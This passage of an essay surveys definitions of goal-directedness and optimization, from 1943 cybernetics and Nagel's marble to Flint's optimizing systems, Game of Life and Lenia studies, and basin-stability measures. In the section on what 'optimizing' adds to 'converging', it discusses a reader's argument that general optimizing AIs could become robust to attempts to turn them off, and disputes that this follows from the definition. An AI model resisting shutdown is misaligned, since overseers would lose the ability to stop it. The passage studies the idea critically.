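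### From torpedoes to kidneys

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) described a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its hands don't move toward any particular final condition. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

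"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, but for a questionable reason. The paper counts behavior as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy, and the marble gets its energy from whoever lifted it up the side. The same rule classifies a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from outside the bird, even though a soaring vulture may well have a purpose, such as reaching a carcass.

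The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came closer to the language of attractors. He thought an animal had to keep certain "essential variables", such as body temperature, within the limits of survival. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine with four magnets that influenced one another. When a magnet swung too far, a switch kept changing the machine's settings more or less at random until all four magnets settled near the middle. A marble only rolls to the attractor at the bottom of its bowl, but the homeostat in effect kept changing its attractors until one was in the right place.

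Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) examined how an animal's actions match events around it. When a pigeon dodges left, the dodge affects both the pigeon's position and how the falcon behind it turns. If the pigeon had dodged right, the falcon would have turned right. Sommerhoff called this a directive correlation. Tugby notes in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) that Sommerhoff defined it by what would have happened in other circumstances.

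### Nagel and the marble

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave perhaps the best-known version in 1961 and defended it in lectures in 1977. He began with two conditions, plasticity and persistence. Behavior is plastic if the system can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. For example, mammals' blood stays at about 90 percent water because, when the level changes, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

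Bedau objects in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble in its bowl meets both conditions, since it also returns to the bottom if someone flicks it. Nagel didn't want to call the marble goal-directed, because then nearly every process would be, and the term would be superfluous. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* also compares the search for stability results in mechanics to biologists' arguments about persistence.

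He therefore added a third condition, that the variables be independent, so that any value of one can occur with any value of the others. The marble does not meet this condition, because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force on it at each distance from the center. The kidneys do, because kidney disease shows that a kidney can work at almost any rate when the blood is 92 percent water, although the way the body is organized links the kidney's rate to the blood's water content.

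Nagel left it unclear which variables had to be independent. Bedau tried six readings, and each one misclassified something.

| Reading of the condition | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | Admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
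| Those restoring forces also work in coordination | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the blood |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Excludes most working goal-directed systems, where one offsets the other |
| They are independent apart from the link the system creates | Admits the marble, since breaking the bowl breaks the link |
| The link between them is not simple and direct | Admits any pendulum with enough added machinery |

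The fifth reading was Nagel's own later one, and Bedau's case against it is not quite right. Nagel's example was the governor of a steam engine, whose weighted arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. A broken bowl is different because it no longer supplies a restoring force. A marble on a spring makes Bedau's point better. If someone unhooks the spring, it can have any length wherever the marble is. When the spring is hooked up again, the marble returns to its resting place after every push, yet it has no goal.

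Bedau concluded that the marble lacks value, and that no amount of complexity would make up for this, because its behavior has to be good for something. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside its head as an organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its motion would now serve a purpose. This criterion handles the marble well, but it has trouble with harmful goals. Tugby recalls a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950 that a weapon could turn out, against its designer's intentions, to seek out innocent people. Such a weapon would still have a target, even though it would do nobody any good.

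### Goals that a system never reaches

A system can have a goal it never converges to, which is a problem for defining a goal as what a system converges to. Rosenblueth and colleagues described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, clearly trying to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

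They compared this to a machine that overcorrects. Suppose a machine measures its error once a second and corrects by some multiple of it. If it corrects by half the error, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude. The target is the same in both cases, but it is an attractor only in the first.

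One could define the goal by what the system would do in better conditions. Tugby discusses a cat crouching at a mousehole when no mouse appears. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. But the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, which was not why it was crouching there. And if the owner would have brought out salmon whenever a mouse appeared, the cat would not have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Tugby doubts that any such analysis can avoid all the counterexamples without becoming trivial. Attractors have the same problem, because most of the points in a basin of attraction are starting points the system never had.

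### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, accepted the marble. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counted a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The definition has four parts:

- a configuration space, which is Flint's name for the state space of the whole system
- a broad basin of attraction
- a target set, smaller than the basin, toward which the system tends to move from anywhere in the basin
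- persistence, meaning that the system still moves toward the same target set after a perturbation.

The system includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. Flint imagined builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, so the chamber as a whole tends toward configurations that contain the finished house.

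Flint's first example was a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

which moves the guess down the slope of (x² − 2)². From 1 the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses eventually settle at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it comes back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

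Flint took the basin to include every number the computer can store as a guess, but some of these don't lead to the right answer. Overwriting the guess with −1 makes the program converge to −1.414. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. After 23, the next guesses are about −25.5 and 40.5, and their magnitude keeps growing. The program still qualifies, because every guess from 0.01 to 15.8 leads to the right answer.

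A satellite in orbit does not qualify. If something nudges it, it moves to a slightly different orbit and stays there, with no tendency to return. (Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a slip, since a limit cycle is a loop that nearby paths approach.)

Flint also proposed three features for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation the system can recover from, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley with a robot programmed to keep it at the bottom is more robust than the ball alone, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The robot and the ball separate easily, but a growing tree doesn't divide this way. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make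 the robot push the ball uphill, but no similarly small change would move the bottom of the valley.

Retargetability is probably the most useful of the three for distinguishing the marble from the commuter who finds another way to work. It also resembles what Nagel wanted from independence, which was a link between error and correction that could have been set up differently. But Flint didn't require optimizing systems to be retargetable and used the property only to compare them. Flint also didn't equate optimizing with having a goal. In Flint's terms, the tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

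### How small must the target be?

Readers of the essay soon asked what "small" meant. Suppose a program turns off one switch, taking two possible starting states to one. If it also turns off ten unused switches, the basin has 2,048 states and the target still has one, so the program looks like a far stronger optimizer, though it does nothing more interesting than before.

Rising entropy causes a similar problem. One reader pointed out that an unevenly heated metal bar tends toward a uniform temperature from a vast number of starting conditions. Flint had already excluded the universe as a whole because nearly all of its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin. The same argument excludes the bar if one counts arrangements of atoms, but if one counts temperature patterns, the uniform pattern is a tiny target and the bar qualifies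 as an optimizing system.

Another reader objected that no closed physical system could satisfy the definition. Liouville's theorem makes this objection exact in classical mechanics. It states that the volume of a set of states stays constant as a closed system evolves, if each state includes the position and momentum of every particle. A broad basin therefore can't shrink into a small target. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, the range of its possible positions narrows, but friction heats the surroundings, and the range of possible molecular motions widens to compensate. The ball has an attractor only in a description that leaves out the molecules. Such descriptions are normal in physics, but they make whether something is an optimizing system depend partly on the choice of variables.

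Some goals also have no target set, since someone who wants to travel as fast as possible never arrives at a final speed. Several readers suggested ranking the system's states and checking whether it moves up the ranking. Flint answered that one can always invent a ranking that any given system moves up, the same weakness as in Thom's measure of complexity. Another objection was that agents learn, so they can reach their goals in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one they are in, while a marble only reaches the bottom of its own bowl.

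### Optimization in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's ideas to John Conway's Game of Life, where one can define everything exactly. The game is a grid of live and dead cells, where each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbors. A pattern is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if the board reaches P whenever the pattern starts in any context from C. The basin of attraction is the largest such C. The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more the pattern resembles an optimizing system.

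The post compares an "eater" to a ball in a valley. An eater destroys small moving patterns called gliders that run into it, leaving only the eater. A glider is like the satellite, because it doesn't return to its old path if a collision redirects it. A block, four live cells in a square, is like a cap on a bottle. The researcher Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a test case because it confines the water to a small set of configurations without seeming to optimize anything. Flint excluded it because a water molecule placed outside the bottle wouldn't move back in.

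The block is harder to exclude. A live cell with no live neighbors dies at the next step, so if someone scatters a few isolated cells at a safe distance from a block, the board soon contains only the block again. According to a correction to the post, any finite pattern would count as an optimizing system by this criterion. The post also leaves open how to measure the size of C and P. The measure could be the number of patterns, the number of live cells, or the length of the shortest program that describes the set, and these may give different results.

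The definition is also looser than that of an attractor, because the board has to reach P only once and could then leave it. The post considers a stricter version in which the board must stay in P.

Its most interesting suggestion is that robustness and retargetability may conflict. One can build a computer inside the Game of Life and change its goal by changing its input. But anything in the surroundings that alters the input also changes the goal, so the computer isn't robust to such changes.

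### Boring optimizers

Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, chose the ranking that Flint had resisted. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of states, and measures the change in bits. Suppose half of all states rank at least as high as the first state, and one in 1,024 ranks at least as high as the last. By one natural way of counting, the system has gained 9 bits. The result depends on the probability assigned to each state, so the problem of the unused switches also arises here, in the choice of probabilities.

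*Defining optimization* acknowledges that no formal definition of optimization is generally accepted. It accepts that attractors represent optimizers, but calls them "boring" and regards agents as the more interesting class. This is more consistent than adding conditions to the definition until it excludes the marble. But it leaves the original question about purpose to a definition of agents, which has to distinguish the commuter from the marble in some other way.

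The group also mentions ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread through the whole state space. The state of such a system cannot stay in a small target forever, so any optimization must be temporary. Flint had made a similar concession, suggesting that a definition might require a system to approach its target only up to some fixed time.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added methods and warnings more than a better definition. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies creature-like patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. It counts how many disturbances of a given type each creature recovers from. Nobody can test every possible disturbance, so the count maps only one slice of what the paper calls a "cognitive basin". The word "cognitive" is generous, because a marble in a bowl would have a basin too.

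Topos Institute's *Composition of attractor lattices* (2026) describes how the attractors of two systems combine when neither system affects the other. For instance, two marbles in separate troughs, each with two dips, have four possible pairs of resting places. Under Flint's definition, the pair is an optimizing system even though nothing connects the marbles. Treating a whole system as one optimizer therefore also requires a rule for which parts belong together.

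*Noise equals control* (2025) argues that noise acts as a form of control in any system subject to random disturbance. If so, showing that a cell behaves like an optimal controller reveals little about the cell. The paper concludes that such a description is informative only if the controller's objective is biologically meaningful.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to supply that meaning by treating goals as transient attractors that constrain an organism's behavior. They ground the difference between success and failure in how the organism maintains itself. Thirst, for example, might create an attractor that disappears once the animal has drunk. This account combines the attractor with something like Bedau's requirement of value, and it excludes the marble, which does nothing to maintain itself. But the torpedo, the standard example from 1943,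 doesn't maintain itself either, so it would presumably have no goal of its own.

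## Which of the 1970s objections apply to attractor definitions of optimization?

The objections to how people used Thom's theorem mostly don't apply to attractor definitions of optimization, which don't rely on the theorem. Three other objections still apply in some form. Critics complained that catastrophe models only restated what everyone knew, that their conclusions depended on the choice of coordinates, and that a modeler could choose the variables after seeing the data.

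Nobody in the recent debate seems to have made this comparison, so it is an argument rather than a consensus among researchers. Flint's essay doesn't mention catastrophe theory, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* cites the 1943 paper about purpose but neither Thom nor Zeeman.

### What the definitions don't assume

The 1970s complaints about missing potentials and about using time as a control parameter don't apply to Flint's definition. A cusp model needs a smooth, generic potential and two control parameters, while Flint's definition needs only a set of states, a rule for how they change, a basin and a target set. A system that spirals in to a resting point can qualify, even though it has no potential of the kind Thom assumed, and so can a computer program that moves in discrete steps.

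Flint's definition assumes so little that little follows from it. A cusp implies hysteresis and a smooth route around the cusp's tip, both of which an experimenter can look for, but the definition implies neither.

The Popperian standard that Sussmann adopted in 1976 doesn't apply to a definition either. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and no observation could have proved that definition false. We judge a definition by whether it's useful. But a statement that applies a definition can be false. For example, "This program reaches the square root of two from every starting guess" is false of Flint's program, because it diverges toward infinity from a guess of 23.

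*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished online note on optimization, rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless someone gives a good theoretical justification for the notion or evidence that it is useful. This standard is demanding too, because meeting it requires showing that calling a system "optimizing" lets us infer something we didn't already know.

### What does "optimizing" add to "converging"?

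Sussmann and Zahler complained that catastrophe models restated the fact that jumps exist. A definition is supposed to restate something, so this objection applies to attractor definitions only when someone uses the term "optimizing system" as an explanation. For example, "the marble reaches the bottom because it is an optimizing system" means only that the marble gets there because it tends to get there.

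Flint acknowledged that dynamical systems theory already calls these systems "systems with attractors". One reader of the essay thought that even the persistence requirement was redundant, since a disturbed system still in its basin must converge anyway.

Flint's persistence requirement excludes some states that have broad basins. In the cusp potential with a = −3 and b = 2, the upper stable state has just merged with the ridge at u = 1. Every state above 1 moves down toward 1, so the basin is broad, but the slightest push below 1 sends the system to −2. The persistence requirement therefore excludes this state, though some mathematicians would still call it an attractor. According to *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018), John Milnor's definition drops the stability requirement and emphasizes that the basin must have a positive size.

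A more serious problem is that "optimizing" suggests effort and resourcefulness, which convergence doesn't imply. Another reader used Flint's definition to sketch an argument for AI risk. As optimizing AIs become more general, they also become robust to more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. That may well be true of some AIs, but it doesn't follow from the definition. Flint's program recovers if someone overwrites its guess but not if someone pulls the plug. Inferring one kind of robustness from the other requires knowing something about the mechanism. The reader who called persistence redundant also objected that the definition groups pandemics and runaway global warming with dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions.

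The best answer to the charge of relabeling is a case where studying attractors reveals something that nobody put in, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* reports one. The experimenters hid parts of the Lenia grid, so nearby creatures lacked information about them. Three of the four species tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The paper treats a creature's shape as its attractor. The creature's heading is free to change because it is equally stable facing any direction. When the experimenters hid small patches of a creature's own body, it made large turns only when recovery was slow and its shape became badly distorted. The paper interprets this as a sign that the creature had come close to the edge of its basin. The fourth species could also face any direction, but it usually died where the others would have turned.

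The link between sharp turns and difficult recoveries is a real finding that might not have held. But it depends on measurements of recovery, and calling the creature's shape a goal doesn't make it more interesting.

Attractors can also be useful because they differ from goals. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies programs that learn by trial and error to reach a given cell in a grid. From each cell, the researchers follow the program's preferred moves until a cell repeats. Depending on the starting cell, the program reaches the goal, gets stuck in a wrong cell, or loops endlessly.

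For example, suppose a program is meant to reach cell 10 of a ten-cell corridor. It steps right from every cell except cell 4, where it steps left. If it starts in any of cells 5 to 9, it reaches the goal. If it starts in any of the first four, it ends up pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever. Knowing the basins, we can say from which cells the program will fail. But if we defined its goal as whatever it converges to, its goal from cell 1 would be to pace, and we could no longer call the pacing a failure.

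### Weak and strong pulls

A list of attractors and basins leaves out how strongly a system pulls toward its target. Take a system that obeys

dx/dt = −x,

and describe it with a new variable, y = sign(x)|x|^100. For positive x this is just x^100, so

dy/dt = 100x^99 × dx/dt = −100x^100 = −100y,

and the same equation holds for negative x. The change of variable is continuous and reversible, and it turns every path of the first system into a path of the second. But the second pull is a hundred times as strong. If x and y both start at 1, then after 0.05 time units x has fallen only to 0.95, while y has fallen to 0.007. Someone who records only which states lead where cannot tell the two systems apart.

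The same is true with more variables. Mathematicians call a resting point a sink if every small disturbance from it dies away exponentially. For any two sinks in state spaces of the same dimension, a continuous, reversible change of variables carries all the paths in one basin onto the paths in the other. This change can even turn a spiral into a straight approach. A marble creeping through cold tar and a guidance system that corrects its course within milliseconds may therefore have the same purely qualitative description.

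One can object that the change of variable isn't smooth enough to be fair. Going back from y to x means taking a hundredth root, whose graph is infinitely steep at zero. If we allow only changes that are smooth in both directions, the rate at the resting point stays the same, so −1 can never become −100. This is a good reply, but it amounts to adding speed to the description, which Flint's four conditions don't include. The reader who sketched the argument about AI risk also proposed measuring performance partly by how quickly the system reaches its target, which would fix this omission.

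### How small is the target?

Requiring changes of coordinates to be smooth doesn't solve the problem of size. Flint's target set has to be smaller than the basin, but a smooth change of coordinates can change how much of the basin the target fills. Suppose the basin runs from 0 to 1 and the target from 0 to 0.1, so the target fills 10 percent of the basin. Now describe the same system with y = ln(1 + 100,000x)/ln(100,001), which is smooth in both directions. The basin still runs from 0 to 1, but the target fills about 80 percent of it.

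Real measurements pose the same problem. Suppose an aquarium regulator takes water with any pH between 6 and 8 and brings it to between 7 and 8. Neither pH nor hydrogen ion concentration is a wrong scale to use, but the target is half of the range in pH and only 9 percent of the range in concentration, because pH is logarithmic. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar complaint about two popular graphs of AI progress, one a nearly straight line and the other an exponential curve. It argues that they are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

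The standard solution is to assign probabilities to states. If every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the target has a probability of 10 percent. That probability stays the same when we switch to y, because the values of y are not equally likely. We then have to justify the probabilities instead of the scale.

Researchers who study resilience have for years used "basin stability", the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random disturbance. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) calculates it from a distribution representing what we know about which disturbances are relevant and how likely each is. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) uses the same idea to study tipping points in the climate. The idea also suggests a clear definition of a "small" target, as one where few of the expected disturbances would leave the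 system in the target if nothing pulled it back.

The answer still depends on what the researcher expects. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) reviews a measure of how much of a chosen "region of interest" a basin fills. Suppose all positive numbers lead to one attractor and all negative numbers to another. If the region runs from −1 to 1, each basin fills half of it, but if it runs from −1 to 9, the basin of positive numbers fills 90 percent.

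Another measure is the shortest distance from the attractor to the edge of its basin, which is the smallest disturbance that could push the system out. But *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) warns that using ordinary distance is seldom justified, because different variables can represent completely different things. For example, there is no general way to tell whether a degree of warming is a larger disturbance than a centimeter of movement.

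The last complaint in Sussmann and Zahler's 1978 paper was that better and simpler mathematical tools existed. Basin stability is arguably such a tool here. An engineer can use it to measure how reliably a system recovers without deciding whether the system is optimizing.

Physics might supply a natural measure. In classical mechanics, physicists describe a particle by its position and momentum together. If we stretch the scale for position, the matching momentum scale shrinks by the same factor, so volumes stay the same even if we replace x with y = x^(1/10). But by Liouville's theorem this volume never shrinks in a closed system, so the measure can show a narrowing of states only if we leave out the surroundings. Even then, physical volume usually isn't what we care about. By this measure, cooling a pile of bricks by one degree narrows its possible states far more than building a house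 out of it does.

### Optimization for whom?

Another way to choose the probabilities is to ask what an observer would have expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* ranking the possible outcomes and asking what share are at least as good as the actual one. Alex Altair develops the idea in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* with an imaginary planet covered in fog, where space probes land all over the surface and roll to the bottoms of craters that nobody can see.

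Suppose a probe rolls to the lowest of 1,024 patches of ground in a crater. An observer who doesn't know about the crater, and thinks the probe is equally likely to stop on any patch, would measure 10 bits of optimization. An observer who knows about the crater would be certain of the result and measure 0 bits. Altair accepts that the measurement can depend on the observer, writing that "there's not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization".

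In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several such measures, one reader objected that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The reply was that the measure is of how surprising the outcome would be if we believed no optimizer was present. That works reasonably well for a rocket, since we can imagine its parts lying on the ground. It's much less clear what the marble's world would be like without an optimizer, since we could imagine a flat bowl or no gravity. Another commenter thought finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem".

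### Choosing the target afterwards

If someone tosses a coin ten times, whatever sequence comes up had a 1 in 1,024 chance. Anyone who then names that sequence as the target can credit the coin with 10 bits of optimization. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges that the same could be done with any path a system takes. Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

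Naming the ranking in advance answers much of this objection. If the outcome comes from the default distribution, the chance of scoring at least k bits is then at most 1 in 2^k, so a score of 10 bits is impressive. Picking the best of several rankings afterwards weakens the result. With 100 rankings to choose from, a score of 10 bits could occur by chance in almost 10 percent of cases. The Gartree prison modelers had a similar freedom when they chose which records to add together.

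The choice of system boundary also matters. One comment on Flint's essay pointed out that a satellite in low orbit converges to something, because air resistance eventually brings it down. It counts as an optimizing system if the target is a pile of scrap on the Earth's surface, but not if the target is its orbit. If it has thrusters that hold it in orbit, air resistance becomes one of the disturbances it overcomes. Someone who waits to see what happens to the satellite can always choose a description under which it succeeded.

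*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is relative to a target that the investigator must name. The target can be a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), a class of such functions or a set of variables. This is better than naming the target afterwards, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the investigator keeps some freedom. If a mouse can't do anything to obtain cheese, walking at random is as good a strategy as any, and a careless definition would count the random walk as pursuit of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this because it is zero for a goal that the system can't affect. The critique then replaces the cheese with black holes, and concludes that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on what we take the world to contain.

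### Can a further condition exclude the marble?

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, which roughly means that the system needs a continuing flow of energy to stay there. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs none, so by this definition it has no goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that this also excludes Lenia's creatures, whose world has no obvious equivalent of energy. The condition is also too broad. A candle flame needs a steady supply of wax and air and returns to its shape after a light puff, but few people would say that it has a goal.

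The Lenia paper suggests grading systems by their attractors and basins instead, with the marble and human beings on the same scale, but it leaves open whether this can work. A change of coordinates would preserve some features, such as the number of directions in which a creature can change and still count as the same creature, but not others, such as the distance to the edge of the basin.

Flint's retargetability is more promising, but a small change can sometimes redirect a marble as well as a robot. In the cusp potential with a = −3, a marble in the upper dip rests at about 1.06 when b is 1.99. If b rises to 2.01, the marble moves to −2. We could exclude this case by requiring that similarly small changes can produce many different targets. The robot meets that condition, and so does a thermostat, but many people would accept including the thermostat.

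The word "small" is a problem here too. Another reader of Flint's essay noted that flicking a switch is a tiny physical change that can stop a powerful system. The reader thought we can't usefully measure the size of a disturbance until we know which part is doing the optimizing, a question the definition was supposed to avoid.

Experiments can address some of these objections. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one. With a thermostat, an investigator would change only the setting and see whether the room's temperature follows. If it does, the investigator has learned more than that the room converges to a temperature, so the charge of relabeling fails. Zeeman had no comparable test for his dog, because he couldn't point to any part of its brain that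 stored "attack" as a goal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that Flint and most of the others never offered their definitions as predictive models of society, whereas Zeeman told readers of a popular magazine how wars start and how to treat a child's self-pity. If Flint's definition turns out to be useless, philosophers and AI researchers will need another one, but nobody will have used it to make practical decisions, such as how to run a prison.

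*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) is one partial exception. It defines an agent with "will" as one that always moves to reduce its expected distance from a goal, instead of adding up rewards over time. The distance serves as a potential. Such an agent can get stuck short of its goal if further progress requires others to act with it, and the others then have to work around it like a fixed obstacle. For artificial agents, the potential certainly exists, because the modeler chose it. Anyone who applied the model to people would face the old objection and also have to justify the choice of distance.

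*Strange attractors as a framework for AI alignment* is closer to what the critics attacked in 1977. The essay suggests helping AI to become good instead of controlling it from outside, and it uses the Lorenz attractor to model how different paths can settle into one recognizable pattern. Losada used the same attractor to describe flourishing teams. The image may be helpful, but it can't mathematically support a claim about an AI's character until someone specifies the variables and how they change.

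Researchers who try to measure optimization have been much more open about their assumptions than catastrophe theorists were. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* holds that the state space, events, probabilities and objectives must all be specified before anyone can state an amount of optimization. *Robust Constraint* lists several choices that Yudkowsky's measure leaves open. In the 1970s, outsiders had to point out most of the comparable gaps in catastrophe theory. Optimization research has also received less publicity, so its reputation has less far to fall. Rosser notes that catastrophe theory's reputation fell less among mathematicians than in other fields, partly because it had never been as high there.

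People who study programs can often compute the attractors that Zeeman had to guess. In a grid world, for example, they can trace where every starting cell leads. They can't do this in the cases that worry people most, where an AI acts in the wider world. Flint's definition covers the whole system, which would then include the people and institutions around the AI, and nobody can list that system's states or write down how they change.
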